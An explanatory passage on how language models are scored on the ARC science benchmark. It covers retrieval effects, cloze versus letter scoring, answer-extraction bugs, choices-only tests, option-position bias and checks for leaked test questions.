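Retrieval looks even less useful on ARC for a newer model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, though its scores with and without retrieval come from different studies. In *Refiner*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave the model ten retrieved passages per question, and it scored 77.1% on the Challenge Set. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that it scores 78.0% without passages, and 81.1% if it writes out its reasoning first.

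Li and colleagues also tried shortening the passages. Their own tool, which extracts the relevant parts and groups them, lowered the score from 77.1% to 71.1%. Another tool, which cut the passages to a summary of about 21 tokens on average, lowered it to 48.0%. Since the model can get 78% with no text, the short summaries must have done more than leave out useful facts. One possible cause is the prompt, which told the model to consider whether the documents contained the necessary information.

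The other model is Qwen3-8B. In *Hit-RAG* (2026), which trains models to reason over long retrieved texts, the unmodified model scores 60.0% on ARC and the trained version with retrieval scores 81.3%, a gain of 21 points over that baseline. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Qwen3-8B scores 93.8% closed-book when its "thinking" mode is on and it reasons at length before answering. That is 12.5 points higher than the trained version with retrieval.

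Differences in prompts and settings could account for much of this 12.5-point gap, so the passages did not necessarily lower the model's score by that much. Still, the comparison shows that 60.0% greatly understates what Qwen3-8B can do unaided. A gain measured from such a low baseline may come largely from questions the model could already answer.

### When passages help and when they distract

Studies that test the same model on the same questions with and without retrieved passages show the effect of retrieval more clearly, although none of the recent ones described here used ARC. Retrieval helps most when the model cannot know the answer. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested two models on questions about Aventuria, a fictional world. Without passages, both models' answers received ratings close to the minimum,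 and every form of retrieval greatly improved them. The few good answers without passages were about facts that also hold in the real world, such as how mangroves take root.

Textbooks and websites repeat the facts of school science many times. Medical facts appear less often than these, but more often than obscure facts. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026), retrieval often lowered the accuracy of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice biomedical questions. Models with about 70 billion parameters stayed within one or two points of their scores without retrieval and showed no consistent gain. The choice of model affected accuracy far more than the choice of what to retrieve.

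Retrieved passages can make a model less accurate by keeping it from using what it learned in training. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model was about six points more accurate with no text than with ordinary retrieved text. Without text, it correctly named the San Francisco 49ers as Colin Kaepernick's team, but when given passages that did not mention the team, it replied that it did not have enough information. The researchers had instructed it to answer only from the text, and when they supplied true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs.

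*MuninAI* (2026) found a similar effect with questions about research papers. One model declined to answer about 75% of the time with retrieved abstracts and 23% of the time without them.

An ARC test can remove this danger by making the model choose an option, but misleading text remains a problem. *RAGStress* (2026) corrupted the passages for 700 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers many academic subjects, and gave them to five models without warning them in the prompt that the text might be wrong. The main effects on accuracy ranged from 10 to 71 points.

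An ordinary search can mislead in a milder way by returning true sentences that point to the wrong option, such as the one about astronomical units. A model that has already learned what a light-year is would gain little from the search and could be led to the wrong answer.

### What else a gain on ARC could come from

If a system with retrieval scores ten points higher on the Challenge Set than a plain model, the passages may have supplied missing facts. But the developers may also have trained the system on similar science questions, as with Self-RAG, or made the task clearer by changing the prompt, as probably happened with Llama 2 7B. A passage can also help a model recall a fact from its training without stating the answer. And a system that searches the live web may find a page with the exam question and its official answer, which would raise its score without any understanding of the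 evidence.

To separate these effects, a tester could give one model the same instructions and options with no passages, with irrelevant passages of the same length, with passages from an automatic search, and with sentences chosen by people. The irrelevant passages would show the effect of a longer prompt alone. The hand-picked sentences would show how much a perfect search could add, as in the test by Boratko and colleagues, if the people choosing them did not know the answers. The tester should also count how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, because a net gain of zero, like ChatGPT's, could mean that the passages had no effect or that they corrected as many answers as they spoiled.

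Even a careful test of this kind would have little to measure with current models, because a model that scores 93.8% closed-book misses only about 73 of the 1,172 test questions.

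## How a model's answer is scored

Hugging Face's leaderboard lists a score of 60.2% on ARC's Challenge Set for Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, while Meta's documentation gives 78.6%. Both tests used 25 worked examples. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) traces the difference to how each testing program got an answer from the model. The leaderboard used cloze scoring, which doesn't show the model the other answer options, and Meta used letter scoring, which does.

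The choice also affects comparisons between models. Llama 3 8B was ahead of the older Llama 2 13B by less than a point on the leaderboard, but by 11 points in Meta's figures.

### Cloze scoring and letter scoring

One Easy Set question asks what the Earth's core mainly consists of. The options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz, and the answer is iron. The two methods handle it like this:

| Method | Text the model receives | What the program compares |
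|---|---|---|
| Cloze scoring | The question, then "Answer:" | The probabilities of "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz" |
| Letter scoring | The question, the four options labelled A to D, then "Answer:" | The probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" |

Cloze scoring only requires a base model to continue a text, as it learned to do in training. OpenAI's researchers used this method for GPT-3 in 2020 because the model did much better with it.

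Letter scoring also tests whether the model can match an answer to its label. If iron is option B, only the list connects the two, so the model has to select iron and then find its letter. A base model may not have learned to do this, though pupils do it without thinking.

Even small details of the prompt can interfere with scoring. Most models treat a "B" at the start of a line and a "B" after a space as different tokens. Gu and colleagues therefore put a space before each letter in the list, so that each label is the same token the model has to produce.

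Cloze scoring has a different weakness, which no prompt can fix. It cannot properly test the option "none of the above", because whether that option is correct depends on the other options, which are not included in the model's input. The program can only measure how likely the phrase is to follow the question.

### Four ways to compare the options

Cloze scoring also leaves open how to compare options of different lengths. Testing programs work with the logarithm of a probability, which turns a long product of small numbers into a sum. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and more negative values mean less likely text. If P(a | q) is the probability of option a after question q, the four common rules are:

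| Rule | Score for option a |
|---|---|
| Raw | ln P(a \| q) |
| Per token | ln P(a \| q) ÷ number of tokens in a |
| Per character | ln P(a \| q) ÷ number of characters in a |
| Relative to "Answer:" | ln P(a \| q) − ln P(a \| "Answer:") |

The last rule measures how much the question raises an option's probability compared with a prompt that contains only the word "Answer:". This is a form of pointwise mutual information calculated from the model's probabilities. ARC's association solver also uses pointwise mutual information, but calculates it from word counts.

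The rules can disagree, as in this invented example:

| Option | Log-probability after the question | Characters | Per character | Log-probability after "Answer:" alone | Relative to "Answer:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **−4** | 5 | −0.80 | −5 | 1 |
| B | −7 | 20 | **−0.35** | −9 | 2 |
| C | −6 | 10 | −0.60 | −12 | **6** |

The raw rule picks A, which is short and fairly likely. Dividing by the number of characters favours B, because its low probability is spread over a long phrase. If the options have 1, 4 and 2 tokens, the per-token rule also picks B. The last rule picks C, because the question makes this unusual phrase about 400 times more likely (e⁶) and A less than three times more likely. The model's probabilities are the same under every rule, but if C is the right answer, only the last rule counts the model's answer as correct.

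Gu and colleagues applied all four rules to 15 base models, using five worked examples per prompt. The averages were:

| Rule | Easy Set | Challenge Set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 77.0% | 43.7% | 33.3 |
| Per token | 76.5% | 46.4% | 30.1 |
| Per character | 78.7% | 47.3% | 31.4 |
| Relative to "Answer:" | 70.0% | 49.0% | 21.0 |

The rule that works best on the Challenge Set works worst on the Easy Set, and the gap between the sets ranges from 21 to 33 points depending on the rule. Gu and colleagues recommend the last rule for the Challenge Set, whose options often contain phrases that a model would rarely produce unprompted, such as "Whirlpool bath", which is less expected than "Bathtub". Subtracting the option's log-probability after "Answer:" removes this disadvantage.

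Gu and colleagues recommend the per-character rule for the Easy Set because it gave the best scores. The subtraction may lower scores there by discarding useful information. If the right option is an ordinary phrase and the wrong ones are odd, favoring ordinary phrases raises a model's score, and the subtraction removes that advantage. Gu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The choice of scoring rule matters most for weak models. Pythia 1B, a small model from EleutherAI, did no better than guessing on the Challenge Set by the raw rule (26.1%) but did better than guessing by the last rule (31.4%). For Llama 3 70B, the four scores ranged from 65.7% to 69.0%.

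Adjusting for answer length can also raise scores by accident. On a set of yes-or-no questions, dividing by the number of characters slightly raised some models' scores, which Gu and colleagues attribute to "yes" having one more letter than "no".

### Learning to answer with a letter

The difference between cloze and letter scoring is much larger than the difference between any two of these rules. These are the results for eight of the 15 models, with the recommended cloze rule for each set:

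| Model | Easy, cloze | Easy, letter | Challenge, cloze | Challenge, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 63.4% | 24.0% | 31.4% | 24.1% |
| OLMo 7B | 78.9% | 27.0% | 46.4% | 27.2% |
| Falcon 7B | 80.6% | 25.3% | 49.7% | 27.2% |
| StableLM2 1.6B | 75.3% | 69.6% | 47.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 84.0% | 70.6% | 54.2% | 52.6% |
| OLMo 7B 0424 | 81.5% | 83.6% | 51.2% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 86.6% | 92.4% | 57.1% | 79.3% |
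| Llama 3 70B | 89.6% | 97.7% | 69.0% | 93.7% |

The eight models with the lowest averages across all the tests scored between 24.1% and 28.1% on the Challenge Set by letter, which is close to chance, and between 31.4% and 49.7% by cloze. Falcon 7B picks the right answer to four in five Easy Set questions when the program compares the options' own wording, although its letter score on that set suggests that it knows no school science.

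For the strongest models, cloze scoring underestimates knowledge more than letter scoring does. Llama 3 70B missed 31% of the Challenge questions with cloze scoring and 6.3% with letter scoring, so it could answer most of the questions it missed in the cloze format when it answered by letter.

A model's size does not determine which format suits it. StableLM2 has 1.6 billion parameters and can answer by letter, while Falcon 7B, with more than four times as many, cannot. OLMo 7B 0424 is the same size as the earlier OLMo 7B but scored 5 points higher on the Challenge Set by cloze and 40 points higher by letter, so it had mainly become better at using the letter format.

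Gu and colleagues repeatedly tested OLMo 7B 0424 during its training on MMLU, a set of questions on many academic subjects. Early in training, the model's cloze score was already above chance, but its letter score was not. After about 400 billion training tokens, the letter score began to climb, and it eventually overtook the cloze score, which had levelled off. Testing only by letter before that point would have missed whatever the model had already learned about the subjects.

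### How much of the challenge comes from the format

Much of the Challenge Set's reputation for difficulty rests on cloze scores. Borchmann (2025), in *ARC 'Challenge' Is Not That Challenging*, argues that the set looks harder than the Easy Set mainly because testers have hidden the options. Developers rarely state which method they used, so Borchmann tested 12 base models both ways and checked which result came closer to the published score. Six of them form three pairs from the same developers:

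| Model | Published score | Options hidden | Options shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 57.4% | 57.4% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.9% | 64.2% | 91.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 59.7% | 59.9% | 83.3% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 91.3% | 70.7% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek 67B | 59.0% | 60.1% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V2 | 92.4% | 70.3% | 92.2% |

In each pair, the newer model's published score was more than 30 points higher than the older model's. When both models were scored by the same method, the difference was between 7 and 12 points. Most of the published gain therefore came from the change in scoring method, which a reader comparing only the published scores would have mistaken for an improvement in ability.

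Borchmann's table labels DeepSeek 67B as a model whose developers showed it the answer options, but this is almost certainly a mistake. The published score is 1.1 points from the result with the options hidden and 25.6 points from the result with them shown. Borchmann also writes that DeepSeek changed methods before V2, and each of the other 11 models is labeled with the method whose result is closer to its published score.

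These differences arise partly because some questions require comparing the options. GPT-4o put 31% of the Challenge Set and 21% of the Easy Set in this category, but these estimates seem too high. Its instructions used a question about the best tool for seeing the cells in an oak leaf as an example of one that needs its options. Most people would say "a microscope" without seeing a list, and a model could well give that answer a high probability too.

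Even if these percentages are accurate, they do not account for the whole effect. If a model only guessed on the comparison questions when the options were hidden, and got them all right when the options were shown, its Challenge Set score would rise by 0.31 × 75, or about 23 points. In Borchmann's tests, Llama 3.1 70B rose by 29 points, from 64% to 93%. The rest must have another cause, perhaps options whose wording the model would not have chosen itself.

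In Borchmann's tests, showing the options narrowed the gap between the Easy and Challenge Sets up to sixfold. Gu and colleagues' results are similar. Llama 3 70B's gap fell by 16.6 points, from 20.6 with cloze scoring to 4.0 with letter scoring. Comparison questions can explain less than half of that drop. They are 10 percentage points more common in the Challenge Set, which on the same assumptions would narrow the gap by 7.5 points.

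A gap in points also shrinks whenever both scores approach 100%, but the ratio between the error rates changed little. Scored by cloze, Llama 3 70B made 3.0 times as many errors on the Challenge Set as on the Easy Set (31.0% against 10.4%). Scored by letter, it made 2.7 times as many (6.3% against 2.3%). The Challenge Set is therefore much easier than cloze scores suggested, but still harder than the Easy Set.

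### Which score to report

Borchmann recommends showing the model the answer options in almost all multiple-choice tests. The exceptions are yes-or-no questions and tasks that ask for the natural continuation of a text. Human examinees see the options, so showing them to the model makes its scores comparable with theirs. The tester also no longer has to choose a rule for adjusting scores for answer length. Borchmann concedes that the order of the options might affect the result and that the model may more easily exploit patterns in them, but considers these smaller problems.

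This is good advice for the models in that study. The smallest had 6 billion parameters, and all 12 scored at least 70% on the Challenge Set with the options shown, so they could all use the format. Following the same advice with Falcon 7B, or with a model early in training, would give a score near 25% that doesn't reflect the model's knowledge.

Gu and colleagues run both the cloze and letter tests and keep the better score. This works for both weak and strong models, but it mixes two kinds of measurement. OLMo 7B scores 46.4% on ARC Challenge with the cloze test, and its later version scores 66.9% with the letter test, so the 20.5-point gain includes both science knowledge and skill with the format. The test used can also differ between the two halves of ARC. Llama 2 13B's Easy score comes from the cloze test and its Challenge score from the letter test, which makes the gap between them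 hard to interpret.

Publishing both the multiple-choice and cloze scores, as Gu and colleagues do in an appendix, takes little extra work and lets readers use each score for a different purpose. Readers who want to know how much science a model has learned can start from the higher score, allowing for lucky guesses and clues in the answer options. The cloze scores show whether two weak models differ in anything besides how well they handle the multiple-choice format.

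Minor changes of wording matter far less. Gu and colleagues changed the punctuation after the letters, replaced "Answer" with "Correct answer" and swapped three of the five worked examples, separately and together. The Easy Set scores of the five models they tested changed by no more than 1.5 points.

### Finding the answer in a written reply

Both methods need access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. They also do not let the model reason before it answers. The alternative is to let the model write a reply and have a program find the answer in it.

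Some models do badly simply because they have to write their answers. Llama 2 7B scored 21.8% closed-book in the Self-RAG study. When Gu and colleagues tested it with five worked examples and no passages, it scored over 52% by either method. This supports the suspicion that retrieved passages had helped it mainly with the task's format.

The program that reads the reply can also make mistakes. Li and colleagues, whose tool shortens retrieved passages, report that the scoring code in earlier work on retrieval marked a reply as correct if the right letter appeared anywhere in it. In their example, a Challenge question describes a city where the morning temperature is 41°F and the forecast is for a sunny, mild day, and asks for the most likely temperature at 2 p.m. The correct answer is C, 78°F. The model chose B, 41°F, but the program marked the reply as correct because the reply mentioned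 option C when explaining why the other options were unlikely.

The code, as Li and colleagues print it, marks a reply correct if it contains the right option's capital letter, even inside a word. The model's reply began with "Based", so it would have been marked correct if the right answer had been B. Any reply containing "Answer" would be marked correct whenever the right answer was A.

Their replacement looks for the word "is" followed by a capital letter from A to E, as in "the best answer choice is (B)", and accepts only the first match. This avoids the false marks, but a reply of "Answer: C", or just "C", is marked wrong. Under this rule, Llama 2 7B Chat scored 18.7% with one kind of heavily shortened passage, well below chance. A likely reason is that many replies had no phrase the program could recognise. The same fault may have contributed to Llama 3 8B Instruct's drop to 48.0% with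 those passages.

Unreadable answers can lower scores even more on harder tests. In *Correct but Unselectable*, Ma, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which a small model writes several candidate answers and a separate program picks one. Their starting system scored 5.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions. Completing unfinished candidates and converting them to the required letter form raised the score to 19.2% without retraining. Guessing would give 25%, so many of the repaired answers were probably still unusable.

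### Why some reasoning models score near chance

These errors are especially likely to affect reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, Manik and Wang (2026) tested seven open models on 238 Challenge questions with three prompts. One asked for the answer directly, one added an instruction to think step by step, and one combined that instruction with worked examples.

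| Model | Direct | Step by step | Step by step with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 94.5% | 89.1% | 93.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 89.9% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 76.9% | 76.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.5% | 34.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6% | 39.5% | 48.7% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 30.3% | 29.4% | 27.7% |
| Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning | 27.3% | 26.9% | 29.0% |

The low scores are not credible measures of science knowledge. Qwen3-8B scored 93.8% on the Challenge Set in a different study, which let it reason at length. The study with the low scores ended all three prompts with an instruction to return a single capital letter and no explanation, even when this followed an instruction to think step by step. Its program also cut off replies at 256 tokens.

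Faulty extraction explains much of the problem for Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters. When Manik and Wang searched its replies more leniently for a likely answer, its accuracy rose from 30.3% to 84.9% with the direct prompt, and from 27.7% to 45.8% with the worked examples. The strict program had found a letter in every reply, so it must often have found the wrong one. Manik and Wang use the lenient figures only to diagnose errors, since a lenient search can also credit an answer that the model did not mean to give.

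In another part of the study, the researchers accidentally made A the correct answer to every question in a set about common misconceptions, and Phi-4-Reasoning scored between 99.6% and 100%. After they shuffled the options and corrected the program that extracts answers from replies, the model scored 10% or less. The original program had probably extracted "A" from almost every reply, regardless of the model's answer. A similar error on ARC would produce scores near chance, because A is right only about a quarter of the time.

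The limit of 256 tokens also affected the scores. Manik and Wang do not report how many replies it cut off, but their timings suggest that it cut off nearly all of Phi-4-Reasoning's. The model took an average of about 4.8 seconds per ARC question, 9.7 seconds on school arithmetic problems with a limit of 512 tokens, and 19.4 seconds on harder mathematics with a limit of 1,024. The time doubled whenever the limit doubled, as it would if nearly every reply ran until the program stopped it. Gemma-4-E4B, by contrast, answered an ARC question in 0.15 seconds with the direct prompt, about as long as it takes to write one letter.

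The limit stopped the model before it could give a final answer, and the extraction program then took a letter from the unfinished reasoning.

Manik and Wang also tried a prompt that suits such models better. It allowed up to four short steps of reasoning and required a last line consisting of four hash signs and the chosen letter. They tested it on 500 Challenge questions with the two larger Gemmas, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning. Average accuracy across the four models rose from 57.9% with the original step-by-step prompt to 89.3%. Even if both Gemmas answered every question correctly, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning must have averaged at least about 79%.

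Some of the gain may come from the reasoning itself, because the new prompt allowed an explanation and the old one forbade it. About 7% of the replies still had no readable answer and counted as wrong. About 96% of the rest were right.

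## Correct answers from cues in the options or from leaked questions

A model may answer correctly while making little use of the question. One item in ARC's Challenge Set is "Which is a fact about penguins?" The correct option is that they can live in freezing climates. The other three are that they are fierce competitors, some of the most beautiful birds, and great pets. A reader can pick the correct option without seeing the question.

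### Tests without the question

A choices-only test measures how often this works. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models (Llama 2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and the much smaller Phi-2) only the lettered options from the 1,165 Challenge questions with exactly four options, and asked for the letter of the right answer. Each ARC prompt also included 25 worked examples (20 for Falcon), also without the questions. The researchers ran the same test on MMLU and on HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday situation.

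The models scored significantly above the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. This baseline is the score from always giving the letter that is most often right, and it is slightly higher than the 25% from blind guessing. The largest margin over the baseline was 33 points, for Llama 2 on HellaSwag, where it scored 58.5%. Larger versions of Llama 2 did better without the question than smaller ones.

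HellaSwag's answers are easy to guess from the options alone because people wrote the right ones and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the two may differ in style. In ARC, examiners wrote both the right and wrong options. A version of T5 trained only on the options reached 72.1% on HellaSwag but stayed close to the majority baseline on ARC. The larger models' success on ARC therefore probably came from what they had learned before the test, not from quirks of wording in the dataset. SciQ may be more exposed to style cues than ARC, since its right answers come from textbooks and its distractors from a program and a second worker.

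### Memory, single options or a guess at the question

A model that had memorised the test might recall the right letter. To check for this, the researchers restored the question but removed all useful information from the options. One prompt repeated the right answer under all four letters, another left the options blank, and a third omitted them. Across all models and question sets, only one result beat the majority baseline, and it did so barely.

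A model might also judge each option separately, for example by distrusting the word "always". To test this, the researchers showed one option at a time, still without the question, and asked whether it was true or false. A model got full credit for accepting only the right option, half for accepting it along with one other, and a quarter for rejecting all four. On ARC, the three models tested scored lower this way than when they saw the options together, so part of their earlier success must have come from comparing the options.

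The models could also have inferred the question from the options. The researchers had each model write a question to fit the four options and then answer it. On ARC, this worked about as well as the choices-only prompt. When the researchers substituted a random question from the test set, scores fell in 11 of the 12 combinations, so the invented questions contained useful information.

The researchers then read a sample of 50 cases in which Llama 2 had chosen the right ARC answer this way. In 43 of them, at least one option answered the invented question. Of those 43 questions, 18 (42%) matched the original in meaning, but with so small a sample the true share could be anywhere from about 28% to 57%. Where the original question was about what happens to a wooden log when it burns, Llama 2 invented one about what happens to the energy stored in a piece of wood when it burns. When it chose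 a wrong option, its question never matched the original.

For a further sample of 100 invented questions, a person with access to Google marked every option that answered each question, and the researchers split the credit when there were several. The 28 questions that matched the original earned 28 points. The other 72 earned about 17, which is no better than guessing, so nearly all the benefit came from recovering the original question.

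### Reasoning models without the question

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the test with 12 newer models, 1,000 ARC questions and no worked examples. All the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7%. These are the ARC scores of six others without the question:

| Model | Direct answer | After written reasoning |
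|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1% | 53.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 45.3% | 48.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3% | 44.4% |
| Command R | 45.3% | 44.4% |

Reasoning helped more when the models could see the question. Across ARC, MMLU and a set of graduate-level questions, it significantly raised accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations when models saw the question, and in 15 when they saw only the answer choices. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer raised its score without the question only slightly.

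The models rarely chose "I don't know" when it was added as a fifth option, and GPT-5 Mini's score after reasoning fell only from 52.9% to 48.5%.

The researchers sorted 180 pieces of written reasoning about ARC options, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B, to see how the models chose their answers. The models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones, noticed what several options had in common, and guessed at the missing question. They sometimes relied on shallow cues, as when one model chose 1.5 from a list of numbers because it looked the "messiest". Reasoning that used shallow cues was more likely to end in a wrong answer.

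A model's guess at the question matched the original in 83% of the cases where it chose the right option and 9% of the cases where it chose a wrong one.

Written reasoning is not a reliable record of how a model reached its answer, so the researchers ran some checks. In one, they altered the options of 42 questions, for example by duplicating the right answer or inserting "banana". Each time, the models either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration. This makes the reasoning useful evidence, but a model could still choose an option first and then make up a question to fit it.

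### Whether guessing the question is a shortcut

Researchers disagree about what it means for a test when models can answer from the options alone. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) treats this as a shortcut around the question. Models trained on only the options scored 87% on HellaSwag and 51% on a ten-option test about images, without the image or the question. The paper regards such scores as a minimum for the share of items that a model can solve without the question.

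Balepur and colleagues reply that some of the strategies use the skills the test is supposed to measure. Pupils with partial knowledge also rule out false options and make informed guesses. To choose the right statement about penguins, a model has to know where penguins live, or at least tell a fact from an opinion.

In other cases, the model's reasoning is hard to defend. One ARC question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, with a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as the options. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only thing that did not belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, it wrongly chose the glass bottle, again as the odd one out.

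Which side is right depends on what the score is used for. If it is meant to measure how much science a model has stored, inferring the question from the options can count as a sign of knowledge, since the model needs some science to do it. The inference is more of a concern if the score is meant to show whether the model can answer users' questions, because users do not supply four options that include the right answer.

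The choices-only score limits how much of an ordinary score can come from the options alone. A model that scores 95% with the question and 55% without it must be using the question on at least 40% of the items. It may also be using the question on the rest, including items it can answer without it.

Results in *BenchMarker* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding flawed questions, support separating the two kinds of success. Models were much more accurate on items that they could also solve from the options alone, perhaps because many of those items are easy. They were slightly less accurate on items that the toolkit flagged for shortcuts than on other items.

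### Preference for a letter or a position

A model may also favour an option because of its letter. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) measures this by calculating a model's accuracy separately for questions whose right answer is A, B, C or D, then taking the standard deviation of the four accuracies. A model that always answers A gets all of the first group right and none of the others, so the standard deviation is large. It is near zero if the model has no preference.

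These are some of their results on ARC's Challenge Set, without worked examples. The last column shows accuracy after averaging over four orders of the options:

| Model | Standard deviation across letters | Accuracy, one order | Accuracy, four orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.2 | 24.9% | 36.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.4 | 36.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.0 | 62.9% | 66.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.3 | 80.7% | 83.6% |
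| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.3 | 84.3% | 85.0% |

Falcon 7B therefore scores at chance when answering with letters partly because it is strongly biased toward some letters over others. When that bias cancels out, its answers show some knowledge.

The first option is normally labelled A, so a preference for a letter is hard to distinguish from a preference for a position. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, so that B might label the first option. GPT-3.5 Turbo's standard deviation on ARC barely changed, from 3.3 to 3.7. When they removed the letters and asked for the text of the answer, it fell to 0.6, so that model's preference was mostly for letters. Llama 2 13B's standard deviation rose from 6.0 to 11.5 when the letters were removed, so position can matter as well.

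### Averaging over reordered options

The remedy in the last column of the table is to ask each question four times, moving every option along one place each time, so that each option appears once under each letter. The program then averages the probabilities:

score of an option = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) / 4

Here p₁ is the probability of the letter assigned to the option in the first order, and the other terms are defined the same way for the other orders. Each option is labeled A once, so a preference for A helps every option once. Across the 20 models in the study, averaging raised accuracy on the Challenge Set by 5.7 points but took four times as much computation.

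*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example from the ARC Easy Set. The question is what type of energy a radiator gives off, and the options are heat, light, solar and electrical. Phi-3-mini answered A in all four orders of the options, so it was right only when heat came first. In the other three orders, it still gave heat probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, with the rest going to the first option.

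A majority vote would be a four-way tie. Averaging the probabilities picks heat, because heat gets a good share every time and each wrong option gets a large share only once. The model would be marked right on an ordinary test in the original order, but wrong on a test that required the same answer in every order. The probabilities suggest that the model leans weakly towards heat, and that putting another option at A can override this.

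Zheng and colleagues also proposed PriDe, a method that needs less computation. It estimates a model's preference for each option letter from a small share of the questions, then divides that preference out of the answer probabilities for the rest. When the estimate used 5% of the questions, PriDe took 15% more computation than a normal test but raised ARC accuracy by only 1.3 points on average.

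Ok and colleagues compared such remedies on 41 open models and ten question sets with at least four options, including both parts of ARC. When every right answer was under the same letter, accuracy was on average 16.7 points higher with a model's best letter than with its worst. PriDe reduced this difference to 9.6 points, and combining each option order with its reverse reduced it to 8.2.

However, PriDe barely reduced the share of questions on which a model changed its answer when the order of the options changed. Combining each order with its reverse did reduce that share, but partly by making the model give the same wrong answer in every order. The share of questions with these consistent wrong answers rose by 6.2 points, while accuracy rose by 2.8 points, so a consistent answer is not necessarily evidence of knowledge.

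Order matters less for accurate models, partly because a model that changes its answer to a question must get it wrong in at least one of the four orders. A model that is right 95% of the time on average can therefore change its answer on at most 4 × 5% = 20% of the questions.

Recent results on MMLU suggest that the position of the right answer has little effect on the strongest models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed all the right answers at each position in turn. Without worked examples, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy varied by 15.3 points when it answered directly and by 5.1 when it reasoned step by step. GPT-5.2's varied by 3.6 points in both cases. Ok and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Sol gave a different answer on 1.6% of questions when they moved the options, and on 1.7% when they repeated the same prompt.

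### Patterns in the worked examples

Worked examples can also provide a cue if their correct answers are all in the same position. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, moved the correct answers on ARC to a single position in both the test questions and the worked examples. For seven of 13 open models, accuracy varied by no more than 1.2 points across the original order and the four altered ones. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy rose from 87.9% in the original order to as much as 94.2%, and a small DeepSeek reasoning model's rose from 64.7% to 78.4%. These gains probably came from the models using the answer's fixed position as a cue.

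To test this without involving knowledge, the researchers made 1,000 questions and their options out of random words and chose the "right" answers at random. GPT-OSS-20B averaged 95.4%, and in its reasoning it explicitly referred to the answers in the worked examples. It scored 96.3% even in the original order, where the right answers were supposedly spread evenly across the four letters. No method could score that high if the answers were unpredictable, so those prompts must have contained another pattern.

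To remedy this, the researchers replace the letters with identical dashes and have the model write out its chosen option. On the random-word questions, this lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy to 54.0%, still far above chance. On ARC, accuracy became more stable for 11 of the 13 models but often fell. GPT-OSS-20B's average dropped from 92.5% to 88.8%.

### Leaked questions and ordinary learning

A model can also answer correctly because the test question was in its training data. This is contamination, and it differs from learning the science that the question is about. With SciQ, the difference is hard to see in practice because most of its textbooks are free online. For the question about which element amines contain, the training data might include any of these:

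| Text in the training data | What a right answer may rest on |
|---|---|
| A chemistry page that explains amines in its own words | Knowledge of the fact |
| The textbook sentence that the worker turned into the question | Knowledge of the fact, perhaps tied to that wording |
| The SciQ record, with the question and its answer | Memory of the test |
| A reworded copy of the question with its answer | Memory of the test, in a form that is harder to detect |

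Only the last two are leaks. The textbook sentence is fair preparation, as it is for a pupil, although a model that can only complete that sentence knows little chemistry. This distinction is harder to apply to the SciQ record because most copies include the passage, so a single file can contain both the lesson and the answer.

ARC has no source textbook, but some of the exams behind it are online, as are copies of both datasets.

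A leak could explain some choices-only results, since a model that had seen an exam might recognise the options and recall the question. Neither study by Balepur and colleagues found a question inferred from the options that was identical to the original. This makes verbatim recall unlikely, but the models may still have remembered the questions less exactly.

### How testers look for leaks

Researchers usually check for leaked questions by searching the training data for runs of words that also occur in a test question. OpenAI's researchers did this for GPT-3 in 2020, using runs of 8 to 13 words for most tests. They had tried to remove overlapping text before training, but a bug left some in. They therefore compared the model's scores on all the questions with its scores on those without overlap, and on most tests the difference was negligible.

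The same analysis showed that a search for leaked questions can flag questions that have not leaked. It flagged more than 90% of the questions in three reading-comprehension tests, but in every case the researchers inspected, the training data contained the source passage but not the question and its answer.

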